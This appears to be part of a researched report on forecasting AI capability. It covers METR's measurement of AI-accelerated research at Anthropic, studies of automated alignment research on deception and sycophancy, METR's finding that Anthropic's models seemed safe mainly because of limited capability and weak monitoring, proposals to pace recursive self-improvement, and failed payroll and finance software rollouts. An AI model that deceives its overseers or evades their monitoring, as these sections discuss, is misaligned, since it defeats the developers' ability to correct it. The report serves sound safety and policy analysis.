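Forecasters need a reliable measure of progress. Kinniment and colleagues conclude in their November report for METR that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Cotra had described part of the problem in March. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of those it had only estimated how long a person would take. The best models succeeded at almost everything else, so the newest models' rankings depended on a handful of tasks.

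METR's estimates of models' time horizons also depend on how it calculates human task times, which it bases on successful attempts only. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raises the time horizons by 28% to 47%. Their growth rate barely changed, but it could still be wrong if METR's more skilled testers did the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

The time horizon can double steadily even if models aren't improving at a steady rate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take humans between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model that improved only slightly could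 cross the first range quickly and appear to have improved greatly. Today's best models are well past that range, but a similar range among longer tasks would mislead forecasters in the same way. It would also be difficult to detect because there are so few long tasks.

Outside software, the time a task takes people may also be a poor measure of how hard it is for AI. According to 新智元, the assumption that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI did not hold on the Remote Labor Index, which includes design, audio and data projects. An architecture firm therefore can't infer much about its own ten-hour projects from AI's ability to do ten-hour programming tasks.

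Much of the recent improvement has come from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. According to Newsroom America, this works best when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. In METR's November tests, models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If the trend mainly reflects training on checkable tasks, it may continue for years without bringing the same progress to work that requires judgment.

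Figures from AI companies suggest that the difference between tests and real work is already large. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the research tasks delegated by staff that would take a person two to four hours. Months earlier, METR had estimated that a publicly available model could succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a person around 12 hours. Naam adds that between June and October, the length of task that agents inside OpenAI complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than AI 2027 or an extrapolation of METR's trend would predict. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to delegate and may give the agents vague instructions. But employers also give vague instructions, so OpenAI's figure is probably more realistic for them.

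### Right about the model and wrong about the task

An employer that predicted in October 2025 that the best score on the Remote Labor Index would rise sixfold by the following July would have been right. If it had also replaced its freelancers with AI on similar projects, it would have received acceptable work on about one project in six.

Before an organization can hand over a task, the model must improve, its performance must carry over to the organization's own cases, and its remaining errors must be harmless or quick to find. For example, the wholesaler's director might give an 80% chance that next year's model will be accurate enough on a benchmark. If it is, there might be a 60% chance that it will be as accurate on the wholesaler's own invoices, and if that is also true, a 60% chance that the clerks can find the remaining errors quickly. The chance that all three happen is about 29%.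 Even if the director were certain about the benchmark, it would rise only to 36%.

A better forecast of AI progress would therefore do little to make this plan safer. Most of the uncertainty is about the wholesaler's own invoices and what its mistakes cost, which forecasters who study models cannot know. The director could remove much of that uncertainty within weeks by testing the wholesaler's current system, although a new model would require another test.

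## AI laboratories handing research to their own models

The hypothetical wholesaler can check a vendor's projection by testing the system on its own invoices. An AI laboratory that hands research to its own models is both vendor and customer. It builds the system, is the first to delegate work to it, forecasts what the system's successor will be able to do, and holds most of the evidence about whether that forecast is right. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, reports that the company is already delegating a growing share of AI development to its Claude models.

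This arrangement has advantages because the laboratory's staff can use a model before anyone else, know how they trained it, and can often fix it when it fails. But mistakes are more serious because the work produces the next model. If the wholesaler's system misreads an invoice, the damage is usually limited to one payment, whereas a flaw that a model introduces into its successor's training could affect everything the successor does, including its work on the model after that.

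### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR investigated whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026, which gave outsiders an unusually close look at such delegation. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and included about 15 staff interviews. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyze the data. METR's list of the internal records, as quoted by Mowshowitz, includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, and forecasts of a future model's results.

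On November 5, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main published measurement behind this conclusion comes from Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index of general capability. The scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty within one method of analyzing the scores. Other methods gave estimates from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

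The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR considers two explanations: the earlier figures for Anthropic may have been too low, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

The 1.9 estimate required non-public information. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's released models alone fit a different explanation, in which progress jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Including the unreleased models makes that explanation hard to maintain.

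METR measured how fast test scores rose. It did not directly measure how much of Anthropic's research the models carry out, or how well. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how far the finding extends to more complex work.

### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, a judgment it calls substantially uncertain. It is more confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, does not explain the acceleration. Ruling out compute doesn't establish how much AI contributed, however, and METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a part in late 2025. The most direct test would be to have some research teams work without AI for a few months, as METR's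 developers did for individual tasks, but a laboratory in close competition with others has little reason to agree to that.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Models improve through better software, meaning better algorithms and designs, and through more training compute. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a month. If the total doubles from two units to four while compute still contributes one, software must contribute three, triple its earlier rate. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

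Software progress depends on the researchers' labor and on the compute they have for testing ideas. If these matter equally and only labor increases, labor has to grow by the square of the speedup, so a two- to threefold speedup takes four to nine times as much labor. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times. On this estimate, each researcher at Anthropic gets about ten days' work done in a day.

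Cotra calls the figure very uncertain but notes that it fits informal reports from Anthropic staff, who estimate their own speedup at about twelve times. That agreement deserves little weight, because people in METR's first developer trial badly misjudged how AI affected their own work. Anthropic had earlier suggested that a model had made its employees four times as productive, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked the company exactly what its survey question was and how long people had spent answering it.

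Code counts are also inconclusive. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers from the increase that coding agents have at least doubled what Anthropic's researchers get done. This inference assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion. Kwa discloses that Claude checked the mathematics but no person other than Kwa did.

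Tadepalli (2026) raises a more basic objection in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, arguing that if AI makes researchers faster, Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute for experiments, since otherwise they would have more ideas than they could test. Allowing for this extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half.

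This assumption matters a lot in the model Tadepalli uses, where software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45 and compute means only the compute for experiments. To triple software progress with labor alone, a laboratory would need about seven times as much labor. If it also tripled the compute for experiments, it would need only three times as much. The same rise in test scores is therefore consistent with very different claims about what the models contribute.

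AI arguably deserves credit for the extra compute too, if the laboratory added it only because AI had made its researchers faster. The distinction still matters for a forecast, because progress that depends on extra compute is more likely to slow down. A laboratory can run more copies of a model fairly quickly, but to add compute it has to buy chips and find electricity for them.

### Evidence that only the laboratory holds

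Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. According to Mowshowitz, that material included the analysis of bottlenecks. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers have to take this largely on trust.

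Anthropic's reason for redacting the evidence is serious, because publishing a method for speeding up AI research would help competitors speed up theirs. Full publication wouldn't have settled the argument, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. Still, for anyone outside Anthropic and METR, the doubling is closer to a well-informed expert judgment than to a demonstration.

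A laboratory's public summary can also differ from its private one. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

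The number two matters because Anthropic had written it into its safety policy. Cotra describes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic meets it when its models improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Before its shares began trading in November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Cotra thinks it had already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models it had in July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

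A rise from 1.97 to 2 doesn't change the danger. But if reasonable analyses of the same scores range from 1.1 to 2.9, whoever chooses the analysis has considerable influence over whether the threshold counts as met. At present the laboratory chooses first, and an outside reviewer sees that choice months later, if at all.

Outside review can catch errors. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion on the evidence presented. It agreed only because other evidence, including METR's own evaluations, had since indicated that the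 model could not do the research in question.

### Research with a score and research that needs judgment

Whether a laboratory can safely delegate research depends partly on whether anyone can tell good results from bad ones. Two August 2026 studies show the difference within alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents at Anthropic work on ten known failures in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods outperformed ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Because these were real research problems, a laboratory that delegates similar ones is relying on demonstrated capability rather than a forecast.

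However, people had already done part of the work by noticing each failure, describing it and finding a way to measure it. Once a failure has a score, an agent can try many methods and check the result of each. The score can also mislead, because a method that makes a model give fewer deceptive answers on a test may leave it just as deceptive in situations the test doesn't cover. In addition, the results come from small models, and the methods may not work as well on the much larger ones that laboratories want to align.

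*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on a task closer to what a research manager does, comparing their choices between 92 pairs of safety research proposals with those of experts. The best model agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs, or about 55, against an estimated 77% for people. Coin flips would match the experts on 46 pairs on average, and would match at least 55 about 4% of the time. Since the 60% score came from the best of several models, it is only weak evidence that models have any of the experts' judgment.

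Newer models have not clearly improved on it. Sarah Wang (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, reran the test in November with three newer models. Two scored close to chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models available, scored below it. The test has so few pairs that a score slightly below chance may be bad luck. Experts can also be wrong about which proposals are promising, so a model that disagrees with them isn't necessarily choosing worse research. To find out, someone would have to carry out both proposals in many of the pairs, which could take years.

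Both studies can be right. A laboratory could reasonably let agents search for ways to reduce a failure it knows how to measure, while people decide which failures to look for and which results to believe. The danger is that the laboratory will treat success at the search as evidence that agents can make those decisions too. This is an easy mistake to make when an overall twofold speedup was measured on well-specified tasks.

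### When a model is safe because it is limited

In October 2026, METR published a review of another part of Anthropic's August risk report, on misalignment in high-stakes settings. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic argued that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

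METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic redacted from the public version, METR thought the company monitored its models less effectively than the public evidence suggested. These redactions made Anthropic look better, whereas METR's unpublished evidence on acceleration seems to have strengthened a finding that many readers would consider alarming.

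If limited capability is the main reason a model is safe, that reason weakens with every improvement. A wholesaler might consider a new clerk a low risk because the clerk can approve payments only up to $100. That limit doesn't show that the clerk is honest, so the wholesaler would need another reason for confidence before raising it to $100,000. A laboratory that hands research to a stronger successor model is in a similar position. It forecasts that the successor will be able to do more of the work, and the more accurate that forecast is, the less the laboratory can rely on the limits that made the previous model safe.

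The successor therefore needs its own safety evidence that does not depend on its being weak. Producing that evidence is research, and laboratories will be tempted to delegate it to the models. They can do so most safely for failures they can measure reliably. But if METR is right that existing methods might miss a higher risk, laboratories lack some of the measures they need, and deciding what to look for takes the kind of judgment that *TASTE* tries to test.

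### A wait before a stronger model helps build the next

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. His sequel, published on November 30, outlines legislation for this. The outline includes a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future models. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially.

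The law would aim to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor, and that successor builds the next, without people taking part or understanding the process. Amodei expects that AI may be capable of this in the near future. Companies have used AI for years for routine tasks such as writing code to filter data, so the law would have to draw a line somewhere between such tasks and full recursive self-improvement. A waiting period is one way to do that.

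Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Safety and security work is exempt, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026). The company also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes Anthropic's shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors.

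Some critics consider the wait far too short. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), supposes that after six more generations of models, Anthropic could no longer stop AI. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. These totals are upper limits, because researchers would keep working during each wait with the help of the previous model.

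Häggström also objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait without guarantees that competitors will do the same. Häggström thinks a company that may be about to destroy the world should stop whatever its competitors do. Amodei (2026) responds to the general case for stopping in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, arguing that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because Amodei believes AI can be built safely. Parekh reports from the same essay that leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waited 90 days on its own could therefore lose its lead. Whether that would make the world less safe depends on how careful the next company is.

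Others oppose the plan because they think it regulates too much. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", in which a company shapes the rules in its own favor. The proposed rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so they would not directly burden small competitors, but they could still favor a company that has already organized its research around them.

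The rule would also be hard to define and enforce. Lorica asks what counts as AI-driven self-improvement. A safety team that used the new model to find errors in training data, for example, might make the next model more capable as well as safer. If Tadepalli is right that research compute explains much of the acceleration, a rule about which model researchers may use would slow progress less than its supporters expect. Tadepalli's analysis favors limits on research compute instead.

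A waiting period, unlike a deployment gate, ends on a set date whether or not anyone has learned anything about the model. Amodei's outline addresses this by adding mandatory tests by the government or licensed outsiders, who could block a model's release and even its internal training. METR needed 77 days to assess the acceleration at one cooperating company. A similar assessment of a new model would fit within a 90-day wait but not within the 14 days that Anthropic has adopted.

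## Failed enterprise software rollouts

Organizations buying ordinary software have also had to choose between finishing an assessment and meeting a deadline. The best-documented examples involve enterprise software, the connected programs that large organizations use to run their accounts, payroll, purchasing and personnel records. Buyers often expect it to reduce administrative work, and some have budgeted for the savings or cut administrative staff before anyone had shown that the system worked. When the buyer is a public body, auditors can later read its emails and test results to establish what managers knew at the time. This is rarely possible for a company that has delegated work to AI.

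### The plan for Phoenix

In 2009, the Canadian government began to replace the 40-year-old system that paid its 290,000 employees. It planned to centralize the pay work of 46 departments and agencies in Miramichi, New Brunswick, and to give all 101 departments and agencies new software called Phoenix, which IBM would customize. *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (Office of the Auditor General of Canada, 2018) reports a budget of 310 million Canadian dollars and expected savings of about $70 million a year, starting in 2016–17.

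Most of the savings depended on employing fewer pay advisors, the specialists who process pay and correct errors. Between May 2012 and early 2016, the government eliminated about 1,200 advisor positions in the 46 departments and replaced them with 460 advisors and 90 support staff in Miramichi. The other 55 departments kept their own advisors, about 800 in all.

Each advisor had previously handled an average of 184 employees' pay files. The responsible department, Public Services and Procurement Canada, expected this to rise to 200 after centralization and to at least 400 with Phoenix. At 400 files each, 460 advisors could handle 184,000 files, exactly the number of employees in the 46 departments. The plan therefore left no spare capacity if the productivity forecast proved too high.

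The department could check the first part of this forecast before it launched Phoenix, because it had already moved 92,000 files to Miramichi. At 200 files each, the 460 advisors could have handled all of them. In July 2015, the department knew that they could handle only about 150 each, or 69,000 in total. The auditors attribute the shortfall largely to a lack of training and experience, since many of the old advisors had not moved to Miramichi. At 150 files each, all 184,000 files would have required about 1,227 advisors, slightly more than the number of positions the government was eliminating.

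The original baseline of 184 files per advisor may also have been wrong, since dividing 184,000 employees among 1,200 positions gives only about 153 each. The gap may be due to vacant positions or to an average taken from a different group of departments. But if 153 is more accurate, the new advisors were about as productive as the old ones, and the mistake was to expect centralization to make them faster.

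The executives in charge of Phoenix did not hire more advisors or recalculate the savings. They still expected each advisor to handle 400 files, even though that now required productivity to rise to 2.7 times its measured level.

### What managers knew before the launch

In 2012, IBM estimated that building and launching Phoenix would cost $274 million, but the government had approved $155 million for this part of the project. The executives removed or postponed more than 100 functions, including the processing of retroactive pay, instead of asking for more money. They also cut the time between the two stages of the launch from seven months to two.

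The department had planned to pilot Phoenix in one department while the old system continued to pay people. The executives cancelled the pilot in June 2015 because Phoenix had major defects and was unstable, and because they could not reschedule without delaying the launch.

The auditors later reviewed 111 of the 984 functions that advisors were supposed to have at launch. Thirty were missing, and 20% of the other 81 had failed their tests. The department did not retest the ones that failed. About 65 of the 111 functions, or fewer than 60%, were present and had passed. Nobody had tested the system as a whole.

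Outside reviews differed in how independent they were. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, a separate government body, hired Gartner, which recommended starting with a few departments that had simple pay rules and running the old system in parallel to compare the results. The Phoenix executives did not consider Gartner's report before the launch. They had more control over a second review, by S.i. Systems, because they approved its questions and chose whom the firm could interview. The firm spoke only to project staff and concluded that Phoenix was ready, despite listing serious concerns.

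In January 2016, 14 departments and agencies told Public Services and Procurement Canada that they had significant concerns about Phoenix. At a meeting that month, representatives of Public Services and Procurement Canada assured senior officials that it had either solved these problems or had procedures for dealing with them. They also warned against waiting, partly because there was too little money and too few pay advisors to keep the old system running. The government had cut the pay advisors because it expected Phoenix to work, and the representatives were now using the shortage as a reason to launch it. Phoenix went live in 34 departments and agencies on February 24 and in the other 67 on April 21.

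### The backlog

The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017) reports that the department responsible for the federal government's Phoenix pay system took four months to recognize that there were serious problems. Outstanding pay requests from 46 departments rose from about 95,600 just before the launch to 494,500 in June 2017. By then, the government owed 51,000 underpaid employees $228 million, and 59,000 overpaid employees owed it $295 million.

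The staff cuts were only part of the cause. The backlog had more than doubled in the year before the launch, which points to centralization, although some of that rise came from departments still handing over their files. Phoenix then added to the work, because entering certain data during pay calculations caused errors, and the department locked advisors out of parts of the system for about five of every ten working days to avoid them. Departments that had kept their own advisors struggled too. If the 46 departments had still had 1,200 advisors, Phoenix would still have worked badly, but more experienced people would have been available to correct its mistakes. In 2026, the deputy minister, Arianne Reza, blamed the failure on underestimating how hard it would be to reorganize the work and replace the software at the same time, according to Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Standing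 Committee on Public Accounts* (2026).

The repair has cost far more than the project was meant to save. GPA's *[Canada] Auditor General to probe federal pay system modernisation* reports that in June 2025 a senior official put the cost of fixing the payroll problems at more than $5 billion. That is about 71 years of the planned savings.

The backlog remained more than nine years after the launch. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026) counted 233,653 late transactions on September 30, 2025, affecting 133,619 employees. Two thirds were more than a year old. The department's figures for six days earlier imply about 186,000 late transactions. The auditors' count was about 26% higher because it included transactions and waiting time that the department left out. When an organization measures its own recovery, such exclusions can make the recovery look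 faster than it is, even if no figures are falsified. In 2017, the auditors' count of outstanding requests was 29% higher than the department's, also because the department excluded some.

By the department's count, late transactions had fallen to 132,000 by March 25, 2026, out of 206,000 waiting. The department also reports that pay accuracy has reached 98.4%, while the auditors cite a finding that 29% of employees had an error in their basic or acting pay during 2024–25. These figures are compatible, because if 98.4% of paychecks are correct and errors occur at random, someone who receives 26 paychecks a year has about a 34% chance of at least one error.

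The government is preparing to replace Phoenix with Dayforce, and the first three organizations should switch in 2027–28. Its preliminary estimate of more than $4.2 billion excludes what departments will spend on the transition. The auditors concluded that officials were managing the project in a way that could deliver accurate pay and value for money. But in January 2026 the department shortened the schedule by three years, partly to avoid the cost of running two systems. The shorter schedule leaves less time for testing and for clearing the backlog.

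The department also expects AI to play "a key role" in managing pay transactions. The auditors found that the department had no plans to measure whether Dayforce would make transactions cheaper to process than Phoenix does, though it has since agreed to develop such measures. If the department introduces AI before it knows what a transaction costs without AI, it won't be able to tell how much AI has saved.

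### Birmingham

Birmingham City Council in England also counted on savings from a system it had not shown to work, although there is no sign that it dismissed staff in advance. It planned to replace its old SAP software with Oracle Fusion for finance, personnel, payroll and purchasing. Computer Weekly's *Auditor* reports that the business case projected savings of £10.9 million over nine years. Novaknown's *Birmingham's £128m Oracle Failure Lands on Residents, Not Suppliers* (2026) gives £27 million, perhaps because it counts different items or years.

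Birmingham City Council originally expected to have its Oracle system running by February 2021 for about £19 million, including only £1 million for contingencies, according to The Stack's *Cost of Birmingham's botched SAP to Oracle migration continues to balloon*. It planned to use the software as Oracle supplied it and change its own procedures to fit, but it customized the software instead, and the launch slipped by more than a year.

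Before the system went live in April 2022, officials received a "red" warning that it could cause late payments and incorrect accounts. Novaknown reports that four core parts had not been tested: the main ledger, the bills the council pays, the money it is owed, and the tool that matches its books to its bank statements. Thomas Foster, of the council's auditor Grant Thornton, said staff had completed testing in many other areas. He suggested that the untested parts had received less attention because they ranked lower on the list of risks. Testing the riskiest parts first is sensible, but the ranking relied on an incorrect forecast of which parts those were.

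All the suppliers advised Birmingham City Council to go live. Computer Weekly's *Why did IT suppliers allow Birmingham City Council to go live* (2025) quotes Mark Stocks of Grant Thornton, the council's auditor, as saying that their advice came with caveats the council should have examined. Novaknown, relying on another account of the auditor's report, writes that the suppliers raised no warnings and that their staff wanted to avoid further delay and protect their reputations. The accounts may differ because the suppliers mentioned particular defects without opposing the launch. Approval from several suppliers is weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions, because all the suppliers benefit when the project proceeds.

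Stocks said there had been "an optimism bias" and that the information needed to stop the launch was available. Grant Thornton found that bad news was unwelcome at the council, or that officers felt uncomfortable passing it on. A more accurate forecast might therefore have changed little in either Birmingham or Canada, because decision-makers already had, or could have asked for, test results that contradicted the forecast they were using.

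The bank reconciliation tool did not work, and the council could not produce auditable accounts. For more than 18 months, the system kept no record of who had changed what, which made fraud harder to detect. In October 2022, the council nevertheless signed certificates confirming that its suppliers had completed their work. When it later challenged one supplier, Evosys, the company produced the certificates in its defense.

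Estimates of the cost of Birmingham council's Oracle project differ mainly in what they include. *Birmingham council faces £216.5M loss over Oracle debacle* (Clark, 2024) reports the highest estimate, from Audit Reform Lab, a group of academics, consultants and activists at the University of Sheffield. Other estimates count only spending on the project.

| Date | Amount | What it includes | Source |
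|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | £20 million | The original project, including schools | Novaknown |
| August 2024 | £131 million | Projected cost of the project, including the rebuild | Clark |
| August 2024 | £216.5 million | Project spending, lost savings and weaker tax collection, up to April 2026 | Novaknown |
| February 2025 | At least £110 million | The failed system and the investment needed to put it right | Computer Weekly |
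| January 2026 | £144.4 million | Forecast spending up to 2027/28 | Novaknown |
| November 2026 | £128.1 million | Spending so far on both attempts, with schools left out of the rebuild | Novaknown |

The £128.1 million is the best figure for what the council has spent, and it is 6.4 times the original budget. The £216.5 million is a better attempt to measure the whole damage, but it depends on how realistic the planned savings were. If the council could never have achieved them, it didn't lose them when the project failed, although it may have spent money expecting them.

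The council effectively went bankrupt in 2023. According to the University of Sheffield, Audit Reform Lab's report blames the council's financial problems mainly on the Oracle system, but also on cuts in central government funding and rising demand for services. Grant Thornton considers the system a contributing factor but not a fundamental one. Neither is neutral, because the report also criticizes Grant Thornton, and Grant Thornton (2024) disputes the criticism.

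The council handled the rebuild differently, requiring a 95% test pass rate and no severe defects. Slashdot's *Disastrous Oracle Implementation At Europe's Largest City Council* quotes a September 2025 report that only 73.3% of tests had passed and ten severe defects remained, and the date slipped to November. The rebuilt system went live in August 2026, and the program's director reported no "showstopper" faults. That is encouraging, but it comes from the person responsible, and by late November the council had not yet closed a financial year on the system.

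### How typical these failures are

Phoenix and Birmingham are well known because they went very badly, so they can't show how often enterprise software fails. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) examined 1,471 IT projects and found an average cost overrun of 27%. One project in six overran its budget by 200% on average and its schedule by almost 70%. These figures imply that the other five sixths came in about 8% under budget on average. The typical project was therefore fairly safe, and most of the risk came from a minority that went very wrong.

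*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022), a larger study of 5,392 projects, finds that overruns follow a power law. Small overruns are common, but extreme ones occur far more often than a bell curve would predict. The paper suggests that this happens because the parts of an IT system depend on one another, so a fault in one can cause faults in many others. Birmingham's overrun of about 540% is extreme, but a buyer who knew this distribution would have considered something like it possible. The council's contingency, about 5% of its budget, would not have covered even the average overrun in the earlier study. Reference-class forecasting, which predicts a project's results from those of similar past projects, therefore has to consider the whole range of results as well as the average.

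Data on cost overruns also leave out some of the worst failures. Canada's pay project had spent its budget of $310 million by the launch, and executives had stayed within that budget by removing functions and tests. A database that recorded only spending up to the launch would list the project as on budget and omit the costs that came afterwards.

Other research finds that firms often benefit from enterprise software. *Investment in Enterprise Resource Planning* (Lorin Hitt, D. J. Wu and Xiaoge Zhou, 2002) compared financial results across many firms and found that those that invested in the software tended to perform better on a wide range of measures. Their performance and productivity slowed shortly after they introduced it. The study had too little data on later years to measure the long-run effect, and better-managed firms may be more likely to buy the software.

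Andrew McAfee (2002) followed a single manufacturer's switch to new enterprise software in *The Impact of Enterprise Information Technology Adoption on Operational Performance*. The manufacturer's deliveries became slower and less punctual immediately after the switch, then improved until they were better than before. One firm can't establish a general rule, but the sequence fits the productivity J-curve, in which productivity falls before it rises.

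These results make early staff cuts look more dangerous, even for a system that will eventually succeed. If performance usually falls just after a launch, a plan like Canada's leaves the organization short of staff when it needs them most. A temporary dip can then create a backlog that outlasts it, because staff must correct old cases while new ones keep arriving. Late cases are often harder as well. The Canadian auditors note that pay transactions become more complex and take longer to process accurately when they are handled late.

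### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

AI models usually improve much faster after purchase than payroll software does, and the buyer doesn't pay for each improvement. Phoenix improved slowly. About a year after the launch, the department added automatic processing of retroactive acting pay, which employees earn while temporarily doing a superior's job. Even then, 40% of acting-pay requests required some manual work. An employer whose AI system fails on a task today has better reason than the department did to expect that a new version will succeed within a year.

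That expectation is of limited use to an employer that has already cut its staff. The hypothetical wholesaler's two remaining clerks fall 270 hours further behind every month. After a year of waiting for a better model, they would be 3,240 hours behind, which is almost 11 months of work for the two of them together. The new model could help clear the backlog, but it couldn't undo late payments or restore a supplier's goodwill.

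AI is also much easier to try than enterprise software. A department can give a model a few hundred old cases and compare its answers with what people did, at little cost and without switching off the existing system. Enterprise software often has to connect to dozens of other systems before anyone can test it properly; Phoenix had to exchange information with 34 personnel systems. An organization can also delegate one kind of case at a time to AI, whereas splitting a payroll or a ledger between two systems is complicated. Overrun statistics for large IT projects therefore probably exaggerate the risk of a small AI project. They are more relevant to a company that rebuilds its whole finance department around AI agents, because many parts of that project would depend on one another.

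Cheap trials help only if managers run them and act on the results. The Phoenix executives cancelled their pilot to protect a launch date, and the low price of an AI trial wouldn't remove that motive.

In another respect, AI is harder to test than payroll software. The Canadian government had more than 80,000 pay rules, but they were written down, so a tester could work out the correct pay for a given case. The department could also list 984 functions and check each one. No list can cover everything an AI system might do with an unusual invoice or an ambiguous complaint. Its mistakes may also depend on small differences in wording, and a new model that fixes some errors may introduce others.

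An AI trial therefore needs a large sample of real cases, and people have to keep checking a sample after the launch. The Canadian executives could have read a list of failed tests and learned that Phoenix wasn't ready. An employer that delegates to AI may have no such list, so it depends more on experienced staff to recognize a wrong answer. Those are the staff it loses when it cuts jobs in anticipation of what AI will be able to do.

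## Studies of delayed returns on new technology

Early losses alone aren't enough to judge an AI project, because good and bad investments can both lose money at first. A manager can defend a losing project by saying that new technology usually costs more than it earns at first. Research on enterprise software gives this defense some support, since firms' performance often fell after a launch and then improved. Economists also have a model that explains why early losses can be a normal part of a good investment.

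### Intangible capital and the J-curve

A company that buys a robot records an asset. If it spends the same money on retraining staff, cleaning up its data or redesigning a process, it usually records only an expense, even though it expects to benefit for years. Economists call the lasting results of such spending intangible capital. In *Intangible Capital and Measured Productivity*, McGrattan (2017) notes that firms invest about as much in research, software, brands and other intangible assets as in tangible ones. National statistics leave out part of this investment, so they understate changes in total output.

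In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) argue that leaving intangible capital out of output statistics matters most when firms adopt a general-purpose technology, one that many industries use and keep finding new uses for, such as electricity or computers. At first, firms use a lot of labor to build intangible capital, which statisticians don't count as output, so measured productivity growth is too low. Later, when firms use that capital, statisticians count the extra output but not the capital that helped produce it, so measured growth is too high. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then rises, roughly like the letter J.

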